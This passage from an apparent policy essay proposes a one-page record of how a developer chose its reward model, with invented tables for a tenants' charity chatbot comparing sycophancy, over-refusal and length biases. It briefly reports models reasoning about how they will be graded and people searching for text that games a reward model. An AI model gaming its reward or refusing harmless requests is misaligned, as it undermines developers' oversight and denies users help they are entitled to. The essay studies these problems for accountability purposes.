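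Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to documenting the choice. Most large developers have access to similar pretraining text, so the design of the rewards may be a competitive advantage. Smith and colleagues list intellectual property, legal risk and security among the reasons companies give for withholding details. A developer could publish the reward gaps and its reasons for the choice while keeping the comparisons, the rubric and the reward model private. A competitor would then learn, for example, that the reward model slightly favours short answers, but not how to build it. However, litigants could still use a measured bias against the developer in court.

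Disclosure might also help people or models game the reward. Anyone with access to a reward model could search for strange text that it scores highly, as Christian and colleagues did. If a product uses that reward model to filter answers or training data, such text might get through. A published record might also end up in the training data of later models. OpenAI finds that its models sometimes reason about how they will be graded, and that this increased slightly during Astra's training. These are good reasons not to release an exact rubric for a reward still in use, but they apply much less to a short list of average gaps, which doesn't show how to get a high score on any particular prompt.

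It is also unclear who would read the record. Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 who work on AI policy. Of the users, 28% felt that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policy group. All three groups cared most about accuracy and privacy. A table of reward gaps would mainly serve the builders and the policy group, who already get more out of existing documents. Users might benefit if journalists or consumer groups explained the table to them, or if the product included a sentence such as "we trained this model to correct you when it thinks you are wrong".

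Most of these objections concern publishing a record. Concerns about secrecy and gaming don't apply to a record kept for internal use, and the legal risk is smaller if fewer people see it. To write an internal record, the developer would still have to compare reward models on something other than accuracy, and investigators could start from that record when a model develops an odd habit.

### What a one-page record could contain

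Suppose a tenants' advice charity is building a chatbot from an open language model with 8 billion parameters. It considers two reward models it could download and a third it trained itself. All the numbers below are invented.

The first part of the record compares the scores that the candidate reward models give. It gives each gap in standard deviations of that reward model's scores for answers to the same prompt, so the columns are comparable.

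| | Download 1 | Download 2 | In-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama | Gemma | Same as the chatbot's |
| Benchmark accuracy | 76% | 76% | 72% |
| Sycophancy: agreeing with a false claim minus correcting it | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Refusal of harmless requests: refusing minus answering | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Refusal of harmful requests: refusing minus answering | +0.4 | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| Length: long version minus short version | +0.7 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
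| Politics: left-leaning minus right-leaning | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Politics: balanced minus one-sided | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.4 |

The second part shows what happens when each reward model picks the best of 16 answers from the charity's own policy.

| | No selection | Download 1 | Download 2 | In-house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a false claim | 18% | 25% | 14% | 8% |
| Refuses a harmless request | 6% | 3% | 15% | 4% |
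| Helps with a harmful request | 8% | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| Average length in words | 210 | 290 | 205 | 230 |
| Takes a side on housing policy | 20% | 23% | 9% | 11% |

The rest of the page is text:

- Choice: the in-house reward model, as the only reward.
- Reason: tenants who are wrong about their rights can lose their homes, so correcting them matters more than benchmark accuracy. Download 2 was the safest on harmful requests but refused too many ordinary questions, such as how to get into one's own flat without a key.
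- Accepted drawbacks: slightly longer answers, and a small preference for left-leaning arguments over right-leaning ones.
- Disagreement: one adviser preferred Download 2 because its answers took sides on housing policy least often.
- Other influences: another company's chatbot wrote 70% of the fine-tuning answers, and the charity does not know what rewards shaped it.
- Approved by: the head of advice, the technical lead and two tenants' representatives, on 3 November 2026.
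- Review: after any change to the reward model, its training data or the policy's base model.

A developer that chose by benchmark alone would have rejected the in-house model and had no reason to prefer either of the others.

The approval line records who was responsible. González Barman and colleagues would go further and have a panel with varied backgrounds and values set the principles that raters follow, within limits based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Two tenants' representatives are a small version of such a panel. González Barman and colleagues accept that a more diverse panel needs more mediation and that a powerful member could dominate it.

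### What the record would cost and miss

For a project of this size, the computing cost is low. With 200 prompts for each of the five tests in the second table, the policy writes 16,000 answers and the three reward models score each one. An 8-billion-parameter model could probably write the answers in a few hours on one good graphics processor. An AI judge then classifies about 3,200 answers, and a program can count the words. Staff time would cost more, because someone has to write the test pairs, check that they differ only in the intended trait and review a sample of the judge's decisions. Two or three weeks of one person's work seems a reasonable guess.

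A large developer would have more to test, since it may combine dozens of rewards. If the combined reward is a weighted sum, the developer can measure each reward's raw gaps once and recalculate the combined gap whenever the weights change, but it would have to repeat the best-of-N tests.

Small tests also give imprecise results. With 200 prompts, a rate of 25% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The difference between 18% and 8% in the second table is probably real, but the charity can't conclude anything from the difference between 3% and 4%.

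The record contains only score evidence and selection evidence, so the trained chatbot could still differ from what they suggest, as Starling-LM did. The charity would have to train a policy with each candidate reward model to find out, which would cost much more than all the other tests combined. It could at least repeat the five tests on the policy it does train and add the results to the page.

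The tests also cover only the behaviours that someone thought to list, and nobody at OpenAI would have listed goblins. Keeping the reward models and a sample of scored training answers, rather than only a page of averages, would allow the charity to investigate unexpected behaviour later.

Finally, the test items themselves contain value judgements. Somebody at the charity decided which claims about tenancy law are false, which requests are harmless and what a balanced answer on rent control looks like. A landlords' association could make those decisions differently and get different numbers on the same form for the same three reward models, so the charity should keep the test items with the record.
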